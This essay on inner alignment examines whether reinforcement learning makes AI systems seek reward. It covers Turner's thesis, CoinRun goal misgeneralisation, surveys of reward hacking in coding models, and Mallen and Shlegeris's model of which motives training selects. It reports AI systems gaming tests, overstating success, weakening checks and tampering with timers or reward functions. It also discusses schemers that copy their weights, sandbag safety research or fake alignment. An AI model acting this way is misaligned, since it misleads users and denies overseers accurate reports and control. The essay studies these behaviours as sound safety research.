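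The example of D′ shows that we cannot tell what an agent cares about just from its calling a scoring function. The example works less well for evaluation-child, who applies his model of his mother's judgement directly to each plan, just as the first agent applies D, rather than predicting what she will say later. We might not be able to tell him and the first agent apart from the structure of their code alone.

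A better way to tell them apart is to look at what each agent would count as a mistake. If value-child discovers that his idea of hard work gives him credit for sitting near books, he will want to correct the idea. If evaluation-child discovers that his mother gives credit for sitting near books, he will go and sit near some. He corrects his model of her when it gets her ratings wrong, since he cares about those, but he has no wish to correct her when she is wrong about hard work. Shah made a related point about an imaginary man who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds. Before putting electrodes in his brain, such a man might study neuroscience to make sure that he would still be the one who felt the satisfaction. So a grader-optimiser can be careful about errors, but not the same errors that worry the people who built the grader.

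This test requires an agent that can treat its own evaluations as possibly mistaken. A bare program that runs D and acts on its output cannot do that. Nothing in it distinguishes a concern for D's number from a concern for diamonds as D counts them, and we cannot use the explanatory account to decide between the two. For the simplest planners, we may have to settle for the structural account and say that the planner optimises P as a mathematical function of plans.

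### Foster's regress

In a comment that Turner's essay quotes, Charles Foster questions the idea that an agent makes decisions through a smaller agent inside it, which interacts with an evaluating part that is not an agent. This leaves unexplained how the smaller agent decides what to do with the evaluations. If it does so through a still smaller agent with its own evaluator, we have explained nothing. At some point a mechanism that is not an agent must produce the decision, and Foster asks why we can't explain the original agent's behaviour in terms of that mechanism from the start.

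The regress can stop quickly, because a few lines of code can follow the rule "carry out the plan with the highest number" without a smaller agent to interpret it. If it stops there, caring about the number consists in using it to choose actions, and the evaluator matters only because its number is used this way. A network could contain an accurate model of its grader's standards and never use it to choose anything. Many language models, for instance, can describe what a strict examiner would object to in an essay, but this ability does not make them care about the examiner's marks.

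Foster's last question is harder to answer for trained networks. Talking about an evaluator inside a network is useful if the network has a separable part whose output we could change to change what the network does. It adds little if evaluation is spread through thousands of small habits. Turner complains that most descriptions of inner-aligned agents describe them only as caring about the outer objective, and says he doesn't know what the inside of such an agent is supposed to look like.

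### Terminal and instrumental pursuit

An agent pursues something terminally if it wants it for its own sake, and instrumentally if it wants it as a means to something else. Evaluation-child works hard at first, but only because hard work gets good ratings. Turner compares trying to control such an agent to building a superintelligent sociopath that cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that it can make toasters only by making diamonds. The sociopath would make diamonds for as long as that arrangement held.

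An agent can also pursue P's output instrumentally. In an example from Mallen and Shlegeris, a schemer that wants a great many paperclips in the distant future tries to get a high reward because the influence this brings will help it make them. A terminal reward-seeker wants a high reward for its own sake. On an ordinary training task, both favour the actions they believe will score well, so both care about P according to the dispositional account alone.

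The schemer behaves differently from an AI that cares about P's output for its own sake once it finds a better route to paperclips. It might copy its own weights to a computer outside the company's control, make a deal with the developers, or do deliberately poor work on safety research, and accept a lower score as a result. To distinguish the two motives, we can imagine that P's output no longer has any of its usual effects. Suppose the robot in the maze learns that the button no longer affects training or the choice of which robot to keep. If it wanted button presses for their own sake, it still wants them, but if it wanted them as a means of survival, it no longer has a reason to touch the coin.

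This is why inner alignment with P requires terminal pursuit. The definition is supposed to tell us what will guide the agent, and an instrumental interest in P guides it only while P's output serves something else. Without the requirement, the definition would include agents that Hubinger and colleagues call deceptively aligned, which behave as though they shared the base objective while they pursue another. Evidence of reward-seeking is therefore not yet evidence of inner alignment, since a model can choose its actions by what it thinks the grader rewards whether it pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

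Turner expects agents to turn some of their instrumental goals into terminal ones over time by storing the results of earlier reasoning. An agent that has often worked out that dying would spoil its plans may simply remember that dying is bad instead of working it out again. Similarly, an agent that first wanted high scores in order to survive could end up wanting them even when its survival is secure.

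### How much care is "primarily"?

On the strictest reading of "primarily", the agent cares about nothing else. Christiano's two-step strategy requires something close to this, and Turner's essay mostly argues against plans that require it. People care about family, sex, art and coffee at once, and Turner expects AIs to have many values too. An agent that cares only about P may therefore be rare, even if agents that care a lot about P are not.

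On a second reading, P comes first and other things only break ties. The agent prefers plan A to plan B if P(A) > P(B), and it considers its other concerns only if P(A) = P(B). The more often ties occur, the more this differs from caring about P alone. If P is a button that the watcher either presses or doesn't, all plans that are certain to earn a press are tied, and the robot's other concerns decide how it gets to the coin. If P gives marks to six decimal places, ties almost never happen, so the other concerns almost never affect the choice. Uncertainty has a similar effect, because the agent prefers a plan with a 0.1% better chance of a button press, whatever else the alternative offers.

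A third reading gives P the largest weight in a sum. Let V stand for everything else the agent cares about, and let w be a number between 0 and 1:

U = wP + (1 − w)V

Suppose a model that writes reports can follow plan A, which flatters the judge and gets P = 10 and V = 0, or plan B, which informs the reader and gets P = 8 and V = 5. It chooses A if 10w > 8w + 5(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 5/7, or about 0.71. So a model with w = 0.6 gives P the larger weight and still informs the reader. Now suppose the model finds a way to flatter the judge that raises plan A's P to 100. It then chooses A if 100w > 8w + 5(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 5/97, or about 0.05.

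| Weight on P | Choice when A reaches P = 10 | Choice when A reaches P = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A (8.0 against 7.4) | A (80 against 7.4) |
| 0.6 | B (6.0 against 6.8) | A (60 against 6.8) |
| 0.1 | B (1.0 against 5.3) | A (10 against 5.3) |
| 0.04 | B (0.4 against 5.12) | B (4.0 against 5.12) |

The model with w = 0.1 has the same goal in both columns; only its opportunities differ. The weight alone therefore doesn't determine what dominates an agent's behavior. A wins if w times its advantage in P is greater than (1 − w) times its disadvantage in V, so we also need to know how much P can vary. The weight also has no meaning until we fix the units, because a judge who starts marking out of 1,000 instead of 100 multiplies P's influence by ten.

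If P has no upper limit and V does, an agent could thus come to act as though it cared primarily about P just by becoming more capable. A cap on P prevents this. If the judge can never give more than 10, the model with w = 0.1 will always choose B over A. Diminishing returns also weaken the effect. If the agent cares about the logarithm of P, the jump from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold from about 0.96 to 0.66, rather than from 0.71 to 0.05.

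The two concerns don't always conflict. Suppose a plan C has P = 9.8 and V = 5, so it flatters the judge slightly less than the original plan A but informs the reader just as well as B. A model with w = 0.9 prefers C to A, since 9.32 is more than 9, so the reader does well even though the model cares far more about the judge. Turner gives the example of someone who wants both apples and bananas and can buy them on one trip to the shop. He expects many of an agent's values to be this compatible, though he also thinks a value can be so weak that the agent gives it up.

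This suggests defining "primarily" by how an agent acts as well as by how much weight it gives each concern. An agent cares primarily about P's output if it pursues that output for its own sake and, when choosing among the options available to it, puts this concern ahead of any others that conflict with it. The definition therefore depends on the range of options, and we should expect the answer to change when the range does.

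Whether an AI cares primarily about the output may also depend on the context. In Turner's view, a value is an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations, so it has no single overall strength. His wish to avoid spiders, for example, affects him only when he sees one. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that Anthropic researchers found to care about reward hacking when it writes code, but that behaves as intended in conversation. Whether that model cares primarily about its score depends on the task it is given.

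Mallen and Shlegeris suggest measuring this by removing a pattern from the network, for example by setting some weights to zero, and calculating how much the probabilities of its actions change in a given context. They propose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)), where p(a) is the probability of action a in the original network and q(a) is its probability after the removal. Suppose a model exploits a faulty test 90% of the time, and 10% of the time once we remove its concern for the score. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the removal changes nothing in conversation, the divergence there is 0. The average would then be about 0.18 if the model spent a tenth of its time on such tests and the rest in conversation, but 1.76 if it only wrote code for faulty tests, even though its weights would be the same. Mallen and Shlegeris offer the measure only as an illustration,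 because the part removed may not correspond to anything meaningful.

A zero also has two possible explanations. The model may care about passing faulty tests only when it is coding, or it may always care about passing them but not encounter any in conversation. Mallen and Shlegeris find the same ambiguity in experiments on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and to remain harmless in others. It might have had different values in the two settings, or it might have had both values throughout but had a reason to act on only one in each setting.

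## Why training on a reward need not produce a wish for reward

A network can become very good at earning reward without containing any concept of reward. This follows from the update rule that trained the maze robot, and one step of that rule can be worked out by hand.

### One step of training

Suppose the robot stands at a fork. Its network gives each move a score called a logit, written z, and turns the two logits into probabilities:

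π(right) = exp(z_right) / (exp(z_right) + exp(z_left))

Both logits start at 0, so each move has a probability of 0.5. The robot happens to go right and the episode earns a reward of 1. The update rule needs ∇ log π(right), which measures how the log-probability of the chosen move responds to a small change in each logit. For the chosen move's own logit this is 1 − π(right), or 0.5. For the other logit it is −π(left), or −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the changes are:

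- z_right: 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05
- z_left: 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05

The probability of going right rises to about 0.525. If the robot goes right again and earns another 1, the next change is a little smaller, 0.0475, because 1 − π(right) has shrunk.

The reward enters this calculation once, as a multiplier. A reward of 10 would have raised π(right) to about 0.73, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.475. The gradient it multiplies is the same in each case, because that gradient depends only on the robot's observation, action and weights. The training program does the multiplication outside the network, so the network never receives the reward as an input.

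### Goals that agree in training

A real network computes logits from features of the scene, using the same weights at many forks, instead of storing a separate logit for each fork. Suppose the robot's network scores each move by adding up three weighted considerations: whether the move leads right, whether it leads towards the coin, and whether the network predicts that it will lead to reward. Each weight starts at 0. In the training mazes the coin is always on the right, so going right satisfies all three considerations and going left satisfies none.

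One rewarded move to the right raises each weight by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After a million such moves, the weights are much larger but still equal. "Go right", "get the coin" and "get reward" receive identical updates as long as they lead to the same moves, so further training on the same mazes will never make their weights differ.

These signals may start with different strengths, though. Suppose the network registers rightward movement with a strength of 1, the coin (a small disk in a busy picture) with 0.5, and expected reward with 0, because it has no such concept. A signal's strength multiplies both the update to its weight and the weight's effect when the robot chooses a move, so the coin ends up with a quarter of the influence of rightward movement.

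| Consideration | Strength of the signal | Relative weight after training | Relative influence on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leads to the coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Leads to reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When we move the coin to the left, the pull to the right beats the pull of the coin by 1 to 0.25, so the robot runs away from the coin it was trained to fetch. If all three signals had been equally strong, the coin and the expected reward would together have outweighed "go right" by 2 to 1. The robot would have turned left, but we still couldn't tell whether the coin or the expected reward had caused the turn.

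This example is simplified, since real networks build and reshape their own signals as they train. But it shows why a learned goal can differ from the specified reward. Both versions used the same reward, and the robot's goal depended on what the network could already represent.

### What the CoinRun agents learned

The CoinRun agents are early evidence for this account, because they ran past the coin when it was no longer at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained them on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used elaboration of the rule above.

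PPO trains a critic alongside the policy to predict how much reward is still to come, and scales the policy's updates by the difference between the actual return and this prediction. The critic is therefore the part of the agent we would most expect to represent what earns reward. But when Langosco and colleagues checked its predictions on 950 images, they were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

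The team then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's predicted reward peaked just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there or come back. The agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to go right even though the critic assigned high value to the wall, so it wasn't pursuing even its own critic's estimate of reward.

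Other games produced different substitutes. One agent earned reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became a substitute partly because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

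The arithmetic above may help explain why placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels helped so much. Once an agent is 99% sure to go right on an ordinary level, 1 − π(right) is only 0.01, so another success there barely changes its policy. Most of the remaining learning then comes from the unusual levels. A goal can even change without any new reward. *CoinRun* describes an agent whose algorithm kept learning on the test levels, where it got no information about reward. It turned back for the coin where an agent with ordinary training stayed stuck at the wall.

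None of these agents had read any text, and it is hard to see how they could have thought "this will earn me reward". The fact that they didn't pursue reward is therefore weaker evidence about language models, which already know a great deal about rewards, tests and graders when this stage of training begins.

### Correct rewards and an unwanted habit

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the training levels were too uniform. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 experiment by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, ruled out that explanation by testing a language model on the same kind of problem it had trained on.

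The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each problem required a short program and listed some test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might give 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing it, which means recognising that particular input and returning the test's wrong answer. The team first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that otherwise it would get no reward. It special-cased 28% of the time.

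The team then discarded the special-cased programs. They sampled ten answers per problem and selected honest ones, and a language model judge filtered out any remaining hacks. Azarbal also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The team then deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 honest solutions that were left. In terms of the update rule, every honest solution got a reward of 1 and dishonest ones got none.

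On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased significantly more often than it had before training. When the team trained on honest solutions without changing the prompt, the model special-cased less often.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. This reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the 146 solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test case was wrong in 20%. In one solution, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect test expectations but then wrote the correct code. For a language model, every word is an action, and all the words in an answer share its reward, as the maze robot's detours did. So training reinforced the talk about passing tests along with the honest program that followed.

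Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. GPT-4o special-cased more often after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had special-cased often before it, did so less. Every model still special-cased more often than it did after the version of training that kept the prompt.

The experiment covers only one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it, and the team says the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The labels were perfect only for the final programs, since nobody graded the reasoning. Commenters suggested training on the programs alone to test whether the effect depends on the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. One commenter also noted that an update makes a piece of text more likely in whatever way is easiest for the network, which may not be the way the text was originally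 produced. So the experiment supports the view that what a model *writes* on its way to an answer affects what it learns, but it is weaker evidence that the model's underlying reasons do.

Still, the model picked up the habit of writing special-cased programs, even though this training never rewarded one. The habit therefore can't have grown because it raised the reward.

### Turner's thesis

Turner, who proposed the idea behind Azarbal's experiment, had been arguing for this picture of training since 2022. His slogan was that reward is not the optimization target. He was writing about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and he defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. The maze robot would be one if it went for the button and left the coin. In a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the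 Optimization Target*, he divided the thesis into three claims.

Reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, and Turner admits that he finished a doctorate on its theory still believing that trained agents try to do this. He now argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so agents selected for high reward need not want it, as people often assume. If the goal is the only red object in the room, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about fitness. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but their conditions include far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

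Turner also claims that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. Designers often give small rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting closer to the coin, that they don't value for their own sake. In his view, a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening some ways of thinking over others. Anyone who accepts this will ask what ways of thinking a given reward will produce in the network, rather than look for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

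Turner's boldest claim is that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily try to raise their reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out that the button changes its weights. It could press the button itself, but it has no motive to, because training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, not about the button. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of binning rubbish, which its present goals give it a reason to avoid.

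Turner allowed for exceptions. He expected capable agents to care about reward a little. He also noted that training on many different tasks might favour reward as a motive, because thoughts about reward are useful in every task, not just in one kind, such as solving mazes. A robot that happened to press the button early on would learn to press it again, so he advised designers to keep the button out of reach until the robot could understand the effect of pressing it.

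The worked example supports the claim about definitions, because the network can earn reward by acting on any of the three considerations, but it doesn't support the prediction. If the robot had gone right *because* it expected reward, that motive would have gained the same 0.05 as the others. The update rule equally strengthens motives that produce the same moves, so the prediction depends on which motives a network has when training begins.

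### Planners, inner learners and well-read models

Some systems use reward, or an estimate of it, when they decide what to do. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches possible continuations and favours moves with a high estimated value, plus a bonus for exploring. Best-of-n sampling is simpler: a language model writes n answers, and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The program selects for the score even if the language model does not aim for high scores. Turner grants that a system which searches exhaustively for the highest reward is optimising reward. He denies that AlphaZero as a whole does so, and suggests that the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation is spent on search when it makes a decision.

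Critics raised a harder objection, that a simple training rule can produce a network that itself learns to chase reward. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives more reward. Suppose first that the network has no inputs and the left lever is the better one. Policy-gradient training teaches the network a habit of pulling the left lever. If we then freeze its weights and swap the levers' rewards, it keeps pulling the left one forever.

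A network with a memory can be fed the history of its own payouts and trained in the same way through many swaps. With its weights then frozen, it pulls the wrong lever a few times after a swap and then changes to the other one, much as a statistician would. For example, the good lever might pay out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, with swaps rare enough that the odds start at 999 to 1 against a recent one. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped (0.8 against 0.2). After four failures in a row, the odds are still about 4 to 1 against a swap, since 4⁴ is 256. After five, they favour a swap, since 4⁵ is 1,024. An agent that wants payouts should switch at that point, and a trained network can come to approximate this rule even though the training algorithm contains no representation of levers or swaps.

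The objection refutes any claim that policy-gradient training *can't* produce a reward-chaser. But this network needed two things that the maze robot lacks: its reward as part of its input, and training that included changes only a network tracking its reward could keep up with. Language models that write code are closer to the network with a memory, because they run tests, read the results and try again within a single episode. However, those results are usually a stand-in for the reward.

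The critics also point out that before reinforcement learning starts, language models have already learned about rewards, examiners, benchmarks and people who game them. Expected reward, which had a strength of 0 in the table above, may already have considerable strength in these models, and training can then reinforce it from the first step. Turner concedes this. He had argued that a wish for reward would have to form early in training, when the agent knows nothing about reward, but he says he no longer endorses that argument because he hadn't understood how much language models learn from text. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs are always after reward, and may come to act it out.

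*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some evidence that such knowledge matters. It tracks models as they train on a flawed reward, regularly probing how much they have learned about what it rewards. Probe scores rise before the models start to hack often. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on the probes had a forecast hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but scored low. This suggests that models learn what the flawed reward favors before they exploit it, although a model can learn what a grader rewards without acquiring the goal of pleasing it.

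Researchers may add some selection of their own, because they keep methods that earn high reward and abandon the rest. A commenter on *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* considers whether this selection could produce policies that care about reward and concludes that it is probably too weak.

### Reward hacking without a wish for reward

When language models began to cheat on coding tests, people asked Turner whether this had refuted his thesis. He answered in the later post that "reward hacking" has covered two different things since 2016. In the first, which he calls specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, for example by hard-coding the answers to the tests. In the second, a model tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner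 thinks that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, while his thesis was about the second kind.

The update rule can produce reward hacking without reward-seeking. Suppose that a model, while trying things out in training, hard-codes an answer and passes the test. The update strengthens hard-coding in similar situations, and after enough repetitions the model hard-codes whenever a test looks faulty. It needs no belief about reward to do this, just as the CoinRun agent needed none to run right. Reward-seeking can also occur without reward hacking, since a model that cares only about its score will work honestly whenever honest work is the best way to get it.

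Turner's main evidence is an experiment called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, about 0.02%. This is evidence against an eagerness to tamper, but it is little evidence about milder ways of wanting reward, and Turner acknowledges that nobody has experimental data on those. He also doesn't take a model's written reasoning at face value. A model that writes that it should do something to get higher reward might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what AIs say in stories, treating reward as a means to something else, or wanting it for itself.

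He has made a falsifiable prediction about systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and not told to maximise reward. He expects that no published result will show such a system meeting two conditions. It would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and it would have to interfere with the reward signal itself. The second condition makes the prediction harder to refute than it seems, because a model that cared only about its score but never found a way to tamper with it would not count as a counterexample.

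Several commenters accepted the distinction but doubted that it was reassuring. One suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the grader checks than to what the user meant. Such a model will sometimes do odd things that training never specifically rewarded, such as interfering with the testing code, because they fit its idea of solving the task. This commenter didn't think o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but thought that if the trend continued, the dangers would be much like those of a pure reward optimiser. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 came to side with the grader over the user, which gives some support to this reading of o3.

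Another commenter asked why the distinction matters in practice, since the two kinds of model behave alike except in the rare case where one of them can overwrite the reward number in memory. Someone replied that it changes the whole strategy, because if developers were confident that a model truly wanted reward, they could stop worrying about what goal it had learned and concentrate on making the reward hard to cheat. This is the strongest reason to distinguish the two here, because only the model that wants reward is inner-aligned with P.

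It is not always clear whether a model has tampered with its reward function or with an input to it. A commenter recalled a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero seconds. If the timer is part of the reward function, this is the kind of tampering that Turner says we don't see. If the timer is an input to the reward function, like the camera in the gripper experiment, the model only fed it a false reading. Someone replied that we could trace the causal chain from the model's action to the stored reward to find where the model intervened, and classed the timer as an input. This establishes what the model did, but we would still have to find out which link in the chain it cared about.

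### How common reward hacking is

By 2026 reward hacking was common enough to distort the scores used to compare models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many of the cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and rated the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of the sessions.

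Many coding benchmarks reuse real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the solution may be in the project's history or on the web. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access.

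Closing these routes doesn't stop models from looking for the answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 tasks from large software projects in a sandbox with no internet access and no trace of the later fixes. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the project's history and then in its raw storage or across the whole disk. Most attempts came on the hardest problems. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the result shows how widespread it is among models, not how often it occurs in everyday work.

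The most detailed comparison across generations comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests. They counted a pass as a confirmed hack only if the record showed how the model had cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating bore on the grade. These are their results for SWE-bench Pro:

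| Model | Tasks passed and compared | Tasks with a confirmed hack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96 | 0% |

On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate dropped from 67% to 11%, so the fall at the end isn't an artifact of the newest models passing fewer of the easily cheated tasks. But the set-ups gave models different access to resources such as project histories and the internet, and Luo and colleagues treat the figures as descriptions of particular test runs, not as fixed properties of the models.

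Reinforcement learning may well contribute to reward hacking. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hacking rates range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, the related model without that reinforcement learning, which hacked only 0.6% of the time. The survey treats this comparison as suggestive because it involves a single model family, and it does not infer any general effect of scale. Other studies disagree about scale. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models hack more, except among OpenAI's GPT models; another benchmark found the same, except among Claude models; and a third found that more capable models hack less.

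We can't tell from these rates whether any of the models want reward. When METR asked a model in 2025 to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, it hacked 95% of the time, compared with 80% without the request. A model that wanted its score above all might ignore the request, but so might a model with a strong habit of hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that a model's hack rate in one setting does not predict its rate in another. That looks more like separate habits than one general wish for reward. However, some loopholes were much easier to find than others, and a model with a steady wish for reward would also have uneven rates if it exploited only the loopholes it noticed.

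## Which motives training by reward favours

Several motives can lead to the same rate of reward hacking, so it helps to ask which ones training is likely to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the essay in which Mallen and Shlegeris define an X-seeker, offers a general method. They treat a trained network as a collection of patterns that push for different actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others according to the behaviour they lead to, so a pattern should gain influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it. A wish for reward is one such pattern, but other motives can gain influence in the same way.

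### A causal graph for a coding agent

Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent whose reward on each episode is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw a graph of what the agent's actions can cause. Simplified a little, it has these links:

- The program affects how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives.
- Those two numbers add up to the reward for the episode.
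- The reward determines how strongly training reinforces the patterns behind the program, and so how much influence they have in deployment. The reward also appears in the log files.
- Influence in deployment affects the distant future, for example how many paperclips there will be.

To judge how strongly training favours a pattern, we work out which actions it would lead the AI to choose, then trace the causal links from those actions to the pattern's influence in deployment. Motives allow a shortcut, because an agent that is good at getting what it wants will usually increase that thing and some of its causes. We can find the thing on the causal graph and check whether influence in deployment would rise with it.

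Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and the reward model gives up to 5 points, including 1 for sounding more confident than the evidence warrants.

| What the agent wants | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A program that does what the user asked | Passes the nine correct tests and reports its doubts | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| Reward on the episode | Passes all ten tests and sounds confident | 10 + 5 = 15 |
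| Paperclips in the distant future | The same, to gain influence | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Passed tests and a confident report, each for its own sake | The same | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| A high number in the log, which it can't edit | The same | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| A high number in the log, which it can edit | Edits the log and skips the task | 0 |

If the average reward is 14, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average would reinforce the patterns behind an attempt that earns 15 and weaken the patterns behind one that earns 13. Training favours other motives over the one the developers intended because the reward is flawed.

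Mallen and Shlegeris sum up their rule as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". The correlation has to hold even when the agent is trying to raise the correlate, which in the log file example is the logged number. An agent that can raise that number only by writing programs that score well also raises the reward that training uses. Once it can edit the log, it can raise the number without raising the reward, and training no longer favours the motive. So we can't say whether training favours this motive until we know what the agent can do.

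### Three kinds of motive that earn the same reward

Besides the agent that wants a high number in the log, three others earn 15 on the task. A fitness-seeker wants reward, and a schemer wants paperclips. The third, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an optimal kludge, has a mixture of narrower motives that together earn the highest reward. Only the fitness-seeker is inner-aligned with the procedure that computes reward. An optimal kludge may want a high score from the reward model, but only as one concern among several.

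Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that tries to do well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. In *Scheming AIs* he put the probability of getting a schemer at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train a model that has coherent goals, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. In the usual account, the model does well so that training won't change its goals. But training keeps adjusting the network even when the model does well. A schemer behaves the same in training whatever its long-term goal is, so the reward doesn't keep that goal fixed. If the goal will drift anyway, the model has less reason to scheme.

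Schemers may also fall slightly short of the highest reward. They watch for chances to act against their developers, and if they mistake a trap for a real chance, training may remove their motive to scheme. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that an AI that understands training in general, but can't tell whether it is in training, will find it hard to tell traps from real chances. They also point out that rewarding an AI for its approach instead of its results would not make scheming less fit, because a schemer will do whatever gets it selected.

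A mixture has trouble with unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a model has learned one habit for faulty tests and another for reward models that score confidence highly, and training then introduces a task where neither helps. If the model knows what would score well there, a general wish for reward will lead it to the high-scoring action at once, and training will strengthen that wish. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising passages. A commenter replied that larger models memorise more of their training text, which might correspond to learning a mixture. Mallen and Shlegeris think a mixture could be enough if developers use only a handful of reward functions, since the model would then need only one motive for each.

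*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, turns the point about unfamiliar tasks into a mathematical model. It sorts attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and tracks how often each kind occurs and how well it does. Both kinds can in principle reach a perfect score. What a model learns on one task also partly carries over to others. Suppose a tenth of each lesson about pursuing reward carries over to every other task, but only a hundredth of each lesson about a local trick does. With 101 equally common tasks, reward-seeking improves 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast as it would on one task alone, and the local tricks only 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 times as fast. In the essay's simulations, a greater variety of tasks can make reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

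This result depends on assumptions that favour reward-seeking. Reasoning about reward has to help on average, and it has to carry over at least as well as local skills do. The model also assumes that improving at a task through one of these does not improve the other. One commenter wanted the model to account for the effort of thinking about reward, because an AI that needs the local skill anyway might gain nothing from the extra thought. The essay proposes experiments on language models to measure these quantities. Until someone runs them, the link between variety and reward-seeking remains a hypothesis.

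### What might break the tie

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method to Bayesian updating, with fitness as the evidence and everything else that makes a motive likely or unlikely as the prior. When several motives are equally fit, the prior determines which of them is most likely.

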